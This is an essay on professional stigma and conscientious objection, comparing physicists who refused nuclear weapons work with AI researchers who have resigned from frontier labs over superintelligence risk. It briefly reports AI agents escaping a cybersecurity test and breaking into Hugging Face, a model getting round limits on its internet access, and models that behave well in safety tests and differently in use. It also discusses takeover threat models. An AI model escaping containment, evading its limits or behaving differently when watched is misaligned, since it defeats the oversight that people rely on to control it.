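# Professional stigma and conscientious objection among researchers asked to build superintelligence

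## How a kind of work becomes disreputable within a profession

Professional stigma is the loss of standing among one's peers because of the work one does. Conscientious objection is the refusal, on moral grounds, to do work one has been asked to do. Both have a history in the sciences. Some physicists refused to build weapons, biologists halted some of their own experiments, and doctors barred colleagues from taking part in executions. In the 2020s, some AI researchers have refused to help build superintelligence, and some of them want the field to regard that work as disreputable until someone knows how to control it.

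Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. No company claims to have one, but several say they are working towards it. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was starting to aim for superintelligence, and Meta put the word in the name of its AI division the same year. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. In 2023 the heads of those three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They worry, roughly, that a system that pursued something other than what people intended, and could out-plan anyone who tried to correct it, might take control away from people for good. This could happen because engineers train a model rather than writing its goals line by line, and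 can only partly check what the training has produced. The danger grows if AI systems come to do the research that produces more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement), because progress could then be too fast for people to check. Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on building it until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

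### Refusing, resigning, disclosing and disobeying

People can object to their work in several ways, but in everyday speech people don't distinguish between them. A conscientious objector declines a task, as when a conscript refuses to carry a rifle or a doctor who otherwise treats every patient refuses to perform an abortion. Objectors can stay in the job, and they need not try to persuade anyone.

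A protest resignation means leaving the job and saying publicly that the work is wrong. Robin Cook did this in March 2003, when he left the British cabinet and told the House of Commons that he could not support the coming invasion of Iraq.

Whistleblowers are current or former staff who disclose their employer's wrongdoing, or a danger it poses, to people who can act on it. Daniel Ellsberg, whom the reference publisher EBSCO counts among the whistleblowers who changed history, gave *The New York Times* classified documents on American strategy in Vietnam.

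Civil disobedience involves breaking a law to change law or policy. A standard example is Gandhi's salt march of 1930, which ended with him openly making salt in defiance of British law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* lists features of the practice that include a principled outlook and the wish to communicate both condemnation and a desire for change. It treats publicity, non-violence and respect for the law in general as less central than people often assume.

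The distinctions between conscientious objection, civil disobedience and whistleblowing matter for AI. An engineer who declines to work on a new model breaks no law, so the refusal is not civil disobedience, and if the engineer tells nobody outside the company, it discloses nothing either. The book chapter *Charting Dissent* distinguishes whistleblowing from both conscientious objection and civil disobedience, and treats it as a form of dissent against unchecked government secrecy.

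It is also unclear whether anyone has a duty to do these things. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that whistleblowers often face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison, and asks whether their acts are therefore better seen as going beyond the call of duty. The same doubt applies to refusing a job. Colleagues may admire someone who gives up a career on principle and still feel no obligation to do likewise. For refusal to become a professional norm, they would have to see it as what any decent member of the profession does.

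### Exit and voice

The usual terms for the choice between leaving and complaining come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). In his scheme, people dissatisfied with a firm, an organisation or a country can leave (exit) or speak up and try to fix the problem (voice). Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and speak up.

People who leave an organization may not see that their departure can weaken opposition inside it. Hirschman described cases, including Nigerian railways and public schools, where departures did nothing to improve the service and removed the people who would have complained most effectively. The same could happen at a frontier lab if the researchers most worried about superintelligence left first, since the remaining staff would be those least inclined to object.

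Hirschman (1974), in an article revisiting his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, added that voice gives detailed information about what is wrong, whereas silent exit gives almost none. Sometimes exit doesn't even show that people are dissatisfied. If unhappy customers move back and forth between equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them. Researchers moving between frontier labs could cancel each other out in the same way, whatever their reasons for leaving.

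People who resign can explain why, but the reprint of Hirschman's chapter describes an "extreme reluctance" among American officials to resign in protest, and some who do leave say little. James Mattis resigned as US defense secretary in late 2018 after deep disagreements with President Trump, but Public Books' *Listen Closely* recounts that he refrained from public criticism until the pandemic. City Ethics, writing about local government, holds that resignations have little or no effect on a bad ethical climate unless the person leaving speaks out forcefully afterwards. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measured result, but it fits Hirschman's point about information. Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. In East Germany in 1989, the departure of so many people drove others, who wanted to stay, into the streets to demand change.

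Hirschman thought that people usually prefer not to speak up. Anyone who favours a public policy will enjoy it whether or not they campaigned for it, so people stay quiet and hope that others will make the effort. Apparent apathy may be strong interest combined with an expectation that somebody else will act. But after watching the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, he concluded that taking part can at times become a reward in itself. He expected this to happen most where the public interest is at stake. For example, customers complain about a food that endangers health, whereas they switch brands if they only dislike the taste.

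Hirschman's example from the early 1970s was the large American universities that held shares in companies accused of pollution or racial discrimination. They generally chose to press management through their votes instead of selling. *The Ethical Investor*, a book that came out of the debate at Yale and that Hirschman quotes, recommended selling only after other efforts had failed, and warned that shareholders who sell may be under "illusions about moral purity". People make the same charge against researchers who quit. The parallel is imperfect because one investor selling a share to another barely affects the company, while a skilled researcher may be hard to replace. The argument over leaving depends largely on how difficult that replacement is.

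### Stigma and dirty work

Stigma depends on what others think of the people who continue the work, whereas exit and voice are actions an individual objector can take. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma*, traced the word to the signs that Greeks cut or burned into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors as a warning to others. He used it for an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but added that a trait that is normal in one group can be shameful in another. He quotes a professional criminal who would look over his shoulder before entering a public library, in case anyone who knew him saw him go in. Similarly, a job at a frontier lab could raise a researcher's standing in one circle and lower it in another.

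Goffman made three further distinctions that bear on professions. He separated people whose stigma others already know about from people who can still hide it and therefore try to control what others find out. He also separated supporting a standard from being expected to live up to it. A businessman may demand ascetic behaviour from monks without thinking he should live that way himself, and he is not stigmatised for failing to. An AI researcher can similarly believe that physicists ought to refuse weapons work and see no implication for AI. Finally, he noted that some people fall short of what others demand and are untroubled by it, because they are normal by their own beliefs. People feel shame only if they share the standard. Goffman thought that most Americans of his day did, and that separate systems of honour were in decline.

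Sociologists call such occupations "dirty work". The American sociologist Everett Hughes published "Good People and Dirty Work" in 1962, drawing on conversations he had in postwar Germany about Nazi atrocities (Press 2021). The writer Eyal Press argues that society at large shares responsibility for the dirty work it keeps out of sight. Scholars after Hughes widened the term to cover any occupation that others regard as tainted. The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner distinguish three sources of taint: physical (garbage, death, danger), social (servile roles, or clients who are themselves looked down on) and moral (work that people think sinful or deceptive).

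In *Contextualizing Dirty Work*, Ashforth and Kreiner argue that high prestige does not protect an occupation from taint, which is relevant to a field as well paid and admired as AI. Defence lawyers and lobbyists have both prestige and taint, and the taint lowers their prestige somewhat. Work can be tainted when a critical mass of observers considers it dirty, even if others disagree. Context also matters a great deal. In one hospital the morgue attendant took off his bloodstained gown before going to the staff cafeteria, while surgeons often kept theirs on, presumably because the blood on a surgeon suggested lives saved. Stigma also changes over time. Actors, shopkeepers and moneylenders once bore a moral stigma that has since faded, while the recession of 2007–09 gave investment bankers a new one. Ashforth and Kreiner concede that research on such changes is thin and that their account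 is partly speculative.

One might expect people in tainted jobs to think poorly of themselves. Ashforth and Kreiner (1999), in *How can you do it?*, start from the finding that mostly they do not, and explain it by the strong group culture that stigma itself encourages. Members of the group defend their self-respect in three ways:

- Reframing changes the meaning of the work. A manager of debt collectors, whom HR Salon's *Somebody Has to Do It* quotes, insists that collectors are there to help customers out of financial trouble.
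- Recalibrating changes how much each part of the work counts. A prison officer might judge the job by the few inmates who go straight.
- Refocusing moves attention away from the bad parts. Staff at an animal shelter dwell on the dog that found a family and say less about the animals that did not.

Managers help with this. In *Normalizing dirty work*, Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues interviewed managers from 18 such occupations and found that they countered the taint by, for instance, supplying an ideology for the work and confronting clients and the public. Interviews with managers cannot show how far their staff believed them. Moral taint is probably the hardest to counter. *Dirty work and dirtier work* argues that people see physically or socially tainted jobs as more necessary than evil, and morally tainted ones as "more evil than necessary", so moral taint threatens workers' identity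 more.

Staff at a frontier lab could easily use all three defences. They could say that they are building a cure for disease (reframing), treat a modest safety effort as the part of the company that really matters (recalibrating), or concentrate on an absorbing technical problem (refocusing). This would not show that they are wrong, because a comforting reason for doing a job can also be a good one.

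### Disrepute inside the field and hostility outside it

Ashforth and Kreiner describe a further defence, in which members of a tainted group compare themselves with others in flattering ways and give less weight to what outsiders think. Public anger can therefore leave a profession's opinion of itself intact, or even unite its members. Much of the public dislikes what criminal defence lawyers do for guilty clients, for example, but the legal profession honours them for it. Plagiarism in an obscure journal is the opposite case, because colleagues may not forgive it even though the public never hears of it.

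Public stigma and disrepute within the profession also work through different people. Outsiders can affect a field through law, investment and how they treat its members socially. Peers decide who gets hired, invited, cited and recommended, and a researcher cannot easily dismiss their criticism as ignorant. Campaigners against superintelligence disagree about which of the two to aim for, and how. Some want the public to shun AI researchers personally, so that friends, suppliers and investors turn away from them. Others would condemn the work without calling the worker evil, because they think personal condemnation keeps people from gradually changing their minds. Research on dirty work gives the second group some support, though most of it concerns people with far less money and status than AI researchers, and outside hostility may still prompt doubts within the profession.

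### Five conditions for a norm

These accounts of shame, taint and departure suggest that a profession needs to meet the five conditions in the checklist below before it can hold its members to a norm against a kind of work. A norm may survive if one condition is weak, but each weakness gives members a way around it.

1. Members can tell what is forbidden. A doctor knows whether he is giving a lethal injection to a prisoner. In AI, people dispute the border between capabilities research, which makes models more able, and safety research, which is meant to make them safe. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably arguably does both. Where the line is vague, anyone under criticism can place their own work on the right side of it.

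2. Members can see who does it. Goffman's people with a hidden stigma lose no standing until someone finds out. A published paper has names on it, but code inside a company does not identify its writers to the rest of the field. The employer's name on a CV is visible, and it is a crude guide, since the same company may employ people to train models and people to test them for danger.

3. Peers, or some body acting for them, can impose a cost. The cost may be informal, such as a refused collaboration or a cool reception, or formal, such as the loss of a licence. Informal costs weigh only on people who care what their colleagues think. Losing a licence also stops the person who does not care.

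4. There is other good work to go to. Alternatives make refusal cheaper, and they also take away an excuse. Ashforth and Kreiner note that as people gain more choice of occupation, others blame them more for low-prestige dirty jobs, even where that freedom is partly a myth. For AI researchers the question is whether other posts offer comparable problems, pay and computing power.

5. Most members think that most others agree. This is separate from whether they do agree. If two-thirds of a field privately object to a line of work and each objector believes that he is in a small minority, the field will look content and nobody will risk a cool reception for saying otherwise. People also differ in their participation threshold, meaning how many others must act before they will. The habits that Hirschman described make the misjudgement worse, because objectors who wait for someone else to speak,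 or who leave without saying why, give their colleagues no reason to revise their guess.

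## Physicists who refused weapons work, and why the weapons laboratories kept their staff

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had come from Britain to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project's scientists designed the first atomic bombs. He left the project in late 1944, and a security officer forbade him to tell his colleagues why. Holdren's obituary of him, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

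Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to make sure that Hitler could not use an atomic bomb unopposed. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", recalls how he lost that reason for working on it. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Towards the end of the year it became evident that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Rotblat wrote this some forty years later and did not claim to remember Groves's exact words.

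Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he wondered why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the first test. Some believed that the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work.

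A joint departure might have reassured the people who feared for their careers, but Rotblat had no chance to arrange one. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos presented a thick dossier alleging that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it. The officer admitted that it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat keep quiet about his reasons for leaving. They agreed he would say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. His colleagues therefore learned nothing about his objection, as with the silent exits that Hirschman described.

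Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published his refusal to help with weapons work. After the Second World War, a researcher at an aircraft company who was working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government. Wiener declined in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), in January of that year according to *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006). He argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it dangerous for scholars to follow their custom of giving information to anyone who seriously asked for it, and that guided missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He also opposed military secrecy, because he thought it would eventually destroy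 science. Instead, he promised to censor himself and publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Wiener conceded that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, and that his protest was therefore a formality. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the American socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and remarked that most scientists seemed happy with their new prestige and unexpected pay rises. Wiener wanted other scientists to know about the case so they could decide for themselves, and hadn't asked them to follow him.

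### The hydrogen bomb

In 1949 the most senior people in American physics objected to an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, had asked its General Advisory Committee whether to make such an effort. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses one to set off the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and its designers can make it more powerful by adding more deuterium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee, whose members included the Nobel laureates Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi.

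None of the eight members present at the meeting of the General Advisory Committee (1949) would endorse an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that the United States should never produce the bomb because it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Russians built one, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other nations to pledge not to build it, and thought it highly probable that existing instruments could detect a violation once it led to a test. The committee did not object to nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report it recommended more effort on atomic bombs for the battlefield. It was advising the government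 and did not ask individual physicists to refuse weapons work.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, declined to work on the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the bomb, had wanted him on the project. In the Nuclear Museum's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, Bethe told the historian Martin Sherwin that he and Teller had visited Oppenheimer in Princeton about two weeks before the committee met, and that Teller left convinced Bethe would now decline. Bethe maintained that he made the decision independently of Oppenheimer, whose own position was unclear to him at the time. He also talked it over with the physicists Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. When the committee called him to testify on whether the bomb was feasible, he volunteered the opinion that nobody should build it. He still kept his connection with the laboratory. In *Comments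 on The History of the H-Bomb*, he lists himself as a consultant to Los Alamos continuously from 1946.

President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. For the next year the main obstacle was technical, because calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed that the original design would probably not work. Ulam and Teller found a different design early in 1951. Bethe presented it at a meeting in Princeton that June, because Teller thought Oppenheimer and Rabi would take it better from Bethe than from him. Bethe told Sherwin that once it was clear how to build the bomb, it was obvious that the Russians could presumably do it too. He went on to work on it at Los Alamos. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* dates the first successful test to 1 November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision. The committee had put the odds of success within five years at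 better than even.

The hydrogen bomb project had few eminent full-time staff. In the National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*, Kenneth Ford, who joined as a young physicist, names only three senior people who came to work on it full time: Teller, Lothar Nordheim of Duke University, and John Wheeler, who gave up a productive fellowship year in France. Staff who had stayed at Los Alamos after the war did much of the remaining work, together with a few "youngsters" such as Ford and Richard Garwin. Three first-rank scientists also served as consultants: Bethe, the mathematician John von Neumann, and Fermi, who had called the weapon evil in 1949.

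Some of the other senior physicists who stayed away would have preferred university research whatever they thought of the bomb, so their absence doesn't prove that they objected on principle. Even if moral disapproval explains most of the shortage, it did not stop the project, which needed a good idea and a modest number of able people. The laboratory could also get more work out of the people it had. York (1975) reports in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, proposed a six-day week and a larger theoretical staff.

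### The charge against Oppenheimer

The government nevertheless took the idea of a talent boycott seriously. In December 1953 Kenneth Nichols, general manager of the AEC, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance (*K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*, 1953). Most of his letter concerned Oppenheimer's communist associations, but it also accused him of persuading other outstanding scientists not to work on the hydrogen bomb and of "definitely" slowing it down. Nichols also alleged that Oppenheimer had privately sent the committee's reports to senior people at Los Alamos to turn them against the project.

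A three-man board heard the case in 1954 and voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority did not find that he had urged scientists to stay away from the hydrogen bomb programme. They thought that others might have joined if he had supported it enthusiastically, and that opposition by him and others had delayed the start of a concerted effort. Press reports, such as Papers Past's *Dr. Oppenheimer Suspended*, listed his conduct in the programme among the grounds for the verdict. According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, the dissenter, Ward Evans, wrote that nothing in the testimony showed that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb's development. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*, Bradbury testified that Oppenheimer neither hindered the programme nor recruited for it.

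The board's majority was therefore punishing a lack of enthusiasm. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the final decision, partly drew back from this. It refused to reinstate Oppenheimer's clearance, but its majority relied on his character and associations. Thomas Murray, a commissioner who voted with the majority, wrote separately that sincere moral opposition to a policy need not make someone a security risk, and that government can command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scientists React to Board Verdict* (1954) records that scientists were still furious. A young physicist with doubts could have read Murray's opinion and still noticed that the best-known opponent of the bomb had lost his clearance.

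Physicists shunned Teller after he testified that he would feel more secure if public matters rested in hands other than Oppenheimer's. That summer at Los Alamos, Robert Christy, an old colleague, refused to shake his hand, and other friends broke with him too. The profession could therefore make life unpleasant for even a very eminent member. But it shunned Teller for testifying against a colleague, and did not treat people this way for only having worked on the bomb.

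### Pugwash chose to talk to weapons scientists

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto, initiated by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, appeared on 9 July 1955 with eleven signatories, including Rotblat. The History News Network's *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb* (2005) calls it one of the most important statements about the nuclear threat. CNDP's *Peace* (2005), which reprinted the text for its fiftieth anniversary, describes it as a call to fellow scientists to confront the danger. The signatories asked scientists to meet and assess the threat and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully, but they did not ask anyone to leave a weapons laboratory.

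The resulting conference met in July 1957 in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village that gave the movement its name. Participants came as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. They talked in private, and nobody had to renounce weapons work, so weapons designers and government advisers could attend. Their presence was useful because an agreement to limit nuclear tests would depend on whether each side could detect the other's explosions, and the people who understood this and had ministers' trust had often worked on weapons themselves. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and were working in the Kennedy White House a few weeks later. Pugwash would have lost much of its influence if it had excluded everyone with a connection to the arms race.

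Historians credit the Pugwash conferences with ideas that later appeared in negotiations. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested monitoring a test ban with sealed automatic earthquake recorders, and Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that such meetings helped change the Soviet position on missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had dismissed the American view that defences would speed up the arms race, yet in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting them.

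Pugwash's influence is hard to separate from what official channels did. *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe* (Panofsky, 2005) recounts that President Eisenhower had already arranged for scientists from the opposing states to work out how to monitor a test ban. Bethe, as a member of the president's science advisory committee, helped persuade the American government to stop atmospheric tests. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, so the laboratories went on designing and testing new warheads. Pugwash may have made the arms race safer, but it neither tried to make weapons work disreputable nor did so.

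### How Livermore's recruits came to see their work

In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, largely because Teller thought Los Alamos was too slow. By the 1980s thousands of people were demonstrating at its gates, and the police arrested many of them. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons, moved to the town late in that decade to find out how the scientists lived with their work. He could not enter the classified areas, so he interviewed staff, went to their churches and joined in local life. He described what he found in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

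Few of the people he met fitted the protesters' idea of them. Some were liberals or had opposed the Vietnam War, and many were churchgoers. They believed that nuclear weapons existed to deter war, and that designing a reliable warhead therefore helped ensure that nobody would use one. Some thought this more ethical than working on conventional weapons, which armies do use.

Gusterson argued that recruits learned this outlook gradually, through the laboratory's routines. They waited for a security clearance, and once they had it they could no longer discuss their work with outsiders, which drew them closer to their colleagues. Nuclear tests in Nevada served as rites of passage. A young designer who saw a test succeed gained standing, and also confidence that people could control the weapons, which supported the belief that deterrence was safe. The laboratory did not need to forbid moral doubt,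 because most staff treated ethics as a private matter that each person settled alone, if they thought about it much at all.

Ashforth and Kreiner found this reframing in other tainted occupations, and it helps to explain why condemnation from outside changed so few minds. The protesters said that weapons scientists were preparing mass murder, but the scientists thought they were preventing it, and harsher accusations did nothing to settle that disagreement. However, Gusterson's fieldwork in Livermore covered people who had taken the job and mostly stayed, so it could not count students whom the protests had deterred from applying.

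A critic of the laboratories, in an essay on the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's website, gives a less flattering explanation, claiming that rapid advancement and unlimited opportunity had lured the vast majority of these scientists. Both accounts could be true, since someone may take a job for the computers and the salary and later come to believe that the work is good for the world.

### Bethe's appeal and the scientists' oath

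In 1995, at the age of 88, Bethe openly called on scientists in all countries to stop creating, developing, improving and manufacturing further nuclear weapons, and other weapons of potential mass destruction such as chemical and biological ones. He argued in *Letter from Nobel Laureate* that individual scientists could influence events by "withholding their skills", whatever their governments agreed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995) describes this as the first such call in the organisation's fifty years. Its endorsers included Garwin and Herbert York, Livermore's first director.

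The federation's president, Jeremy Stone, released the appeal at a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima. Pugwash had never issued one like it, though an official admitted its leaders had considered doing so. Observers there thought scientists find it much easier to call on governments than on colleagues, because an appeal to colleagues implies censure of those who disagree. Several welcomed the appeal as a precedent, and nearly all the Pugwash council members present endorsed it.

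People who agreed on the appeal still disagreed about the atomic bombings of Japan. At the same conference Rotblat, by then president of Pugwash, apologised to the Japanese people for the bombs, and Stone stood up to object. Bethe thought that the bombing of Hiroshima had saved lives. He also told the Christian Science Monitor, in *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb*, that the world could not go to zero nuclear weapons, and that 50 would be enough to deal with rogue states.

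The appeal was easier to sign because the Cold War was over, the United States had stopped testing in 1992, and endorsers like Bethe and York had finished their careers as weapons designers. In 1997 Bethe also wrote to President Clinton, asking him to rule out research on new types of weapon (*Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997).

Others wanted to reach scientists before they took their first job. In 1968 the philosopher Karl Popper suggested that science students take a version of the doctors' Hippocratic oath that put loyalty to mankind above loyalty to teachers or colleagues. Rotblat, who shared the 1995 peace prize with Pugwash, proposed a voluntary oath in his Nobel lecture that December, and an American student group linked to Pugwash circulated a pledge not to use one's education to harm people or the environment. Such an oath could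 prompt discussion that most science degrees omit. But its wording is so general that many of the weapons designers Gusterson studied could have sworn it sincerely, and nobody could have penalised a scientist who broke it.

### The physicists on the five conditions

1. Physicists could partly tell what was forbidden. Designing a bomb is easy to recognise, but the objectors drew the line in different places. Wiener withheld a paper about missiles, the 1949 committee opposed one kind of bomb while asking for more of another, and Bethe objected in 1995 to further weapons but not to keeping some old ones.

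2. They could only sometimes see who was doing it. Employment at Los Alamos or Livermore was public, though secrecy hid what each person worked on. Consultants could design weapons and keep their university chairs.

3. Peers imposed almost no cost for weapons work. The formal penalty that mattered, the loss of a clearance, belonged to the government, which used it on the most prominent opponent of the hydrogen bomb.

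4. There was plenty of other good work. Rotblat moved into medical physics, and American universities were expanding. This made refusal affordable for many physicists, but it didn't empty the laboratories, because enough people wanted to be there.

5. Physicists had little chance to learn how many colleagues agreed with them. Rotblat had to hide his reasons, and the text of the committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s. A graduate student whom Los Alamos tried to recruit in 1950 could not have read that every member present had opposed the crash programme.

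## AI researchers who resigned or refused, and what their leaving changed

Rotblat had to give his colleagues a cover story when he left Los Alamos, but AI researchers who quit can publish their real reasons right away. Since 2023, about a dozen well-known people have said publicly that they left a frontier lab at least partly because of the danger. Some fear superintelligence, some distrust how their employer handles risk, and some came to doubt that the world is safer if their own company stays ahead.

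Joseph Redmon's earlier refusal was unrelated to superintelligence. He was the American computer scientist behind YOLO, a widely used program that finds and labels objects in images fast enough for live video. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. By giving up a whole subject rather than just an employer, he went further than most of the later objectors. But the YOLO code was public, and in April 2020 Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues published a fourth version without him.

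### Fear of superintelligence that nobody can control

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work, was decades away, but no longer did. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton was 75 and said that Google had acted very responsibly, so his departure was hardly a protest against the company.

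Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022, resigned in 2024 after losing confidence in the company. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for what would come with it. He had tried to change things from inside, but recalled that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, agreeing, and then doing nothing (Huxiu, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, 2026, a Chinese digest of New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left the labs). He also refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this put his equity at risk.

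Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out within four years how to make superintelligent systems safe. Leike wrote that building machines smarter than people was inherently dangerous, and that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He therefore objected to the company's priorities as much as to the technology. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

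Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years making models more capable through pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic. He had moved because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety seriously. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprints his public statement and part of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. He thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry agreed to slow down.

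Coxon told New York Magazine that he made up his mind after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the next year. He had assumed that society would take superintelligence seriously as it came closer. As he remembers the conversation, some of those present no longer expected regulation in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He was also frightened of the models Anthropic would train next. Researchers still had to supply the ideas and supervise the AI systems that helped them, but he thought a model a generation or so later might have ideas as good as theirs and do the research by itself.

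He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He asked whether other lab researchers should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions, but he did not tell them to quit. He was optimistic that the American labs could agree on a slower pace, but he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race. He said that stopping one might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

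Robert O'Callahan left Google DeepMind the same month because he thought his work on chip design would speed up AI. Chip design contributes only indirectly to training a model, but better chips make every later model cheaper to train.

Vie McCoy, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on 4 December 2026. McCoy thinks "permanent human disempowerment", in which people might live comfortably while machines make the decisions that matter, is more likely than extinction. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) quotes McCoy's shorthand for this, "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)". P(doom) is researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

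### Distrust of the safety culture

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped write the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging when a model has become dangerous, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* that called the company's culture broken. OpenAI practises "iterative deployment", meaning it releases a system, watches what goes wrong and then improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. In July, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and later another model got round limits on its internet access.

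Robinson accepted that people make mistakes, but argued that nuclear power plants and busy airports have enough redundancy and careful planning to stop a single error from becoming a disaster, and that the AI labs have far less of both. He also warned, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, that a model may recognise a safety test, behave well in it and act quite differently in use. If so, a company that relies on finding faults after release may find the worst ones too late.

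A lab that brought in engineers from those industries and built in more redundancy could answer much of this criticism. These changes would not satisfy Coxon, who thinks that one company cannot build superintelligence responsibly on its own, however well it is run. Robinson had mixed feelings about leaving. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of outlook, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible.

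Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, gave much less specific reasons when he left in February 2026. He wrote to colleagues that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he hoped to study poetry. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma explained soon afterwards, in *Why I Left Anthropic*, that he had only meant to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read it. In Hirschman's terms the letter was closer to silent exit than to voice, because it gave Anthropic little to act on, whereas an OpenAI manager could check each of Robinson's complaints.

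### Doubt that one's own company must lead

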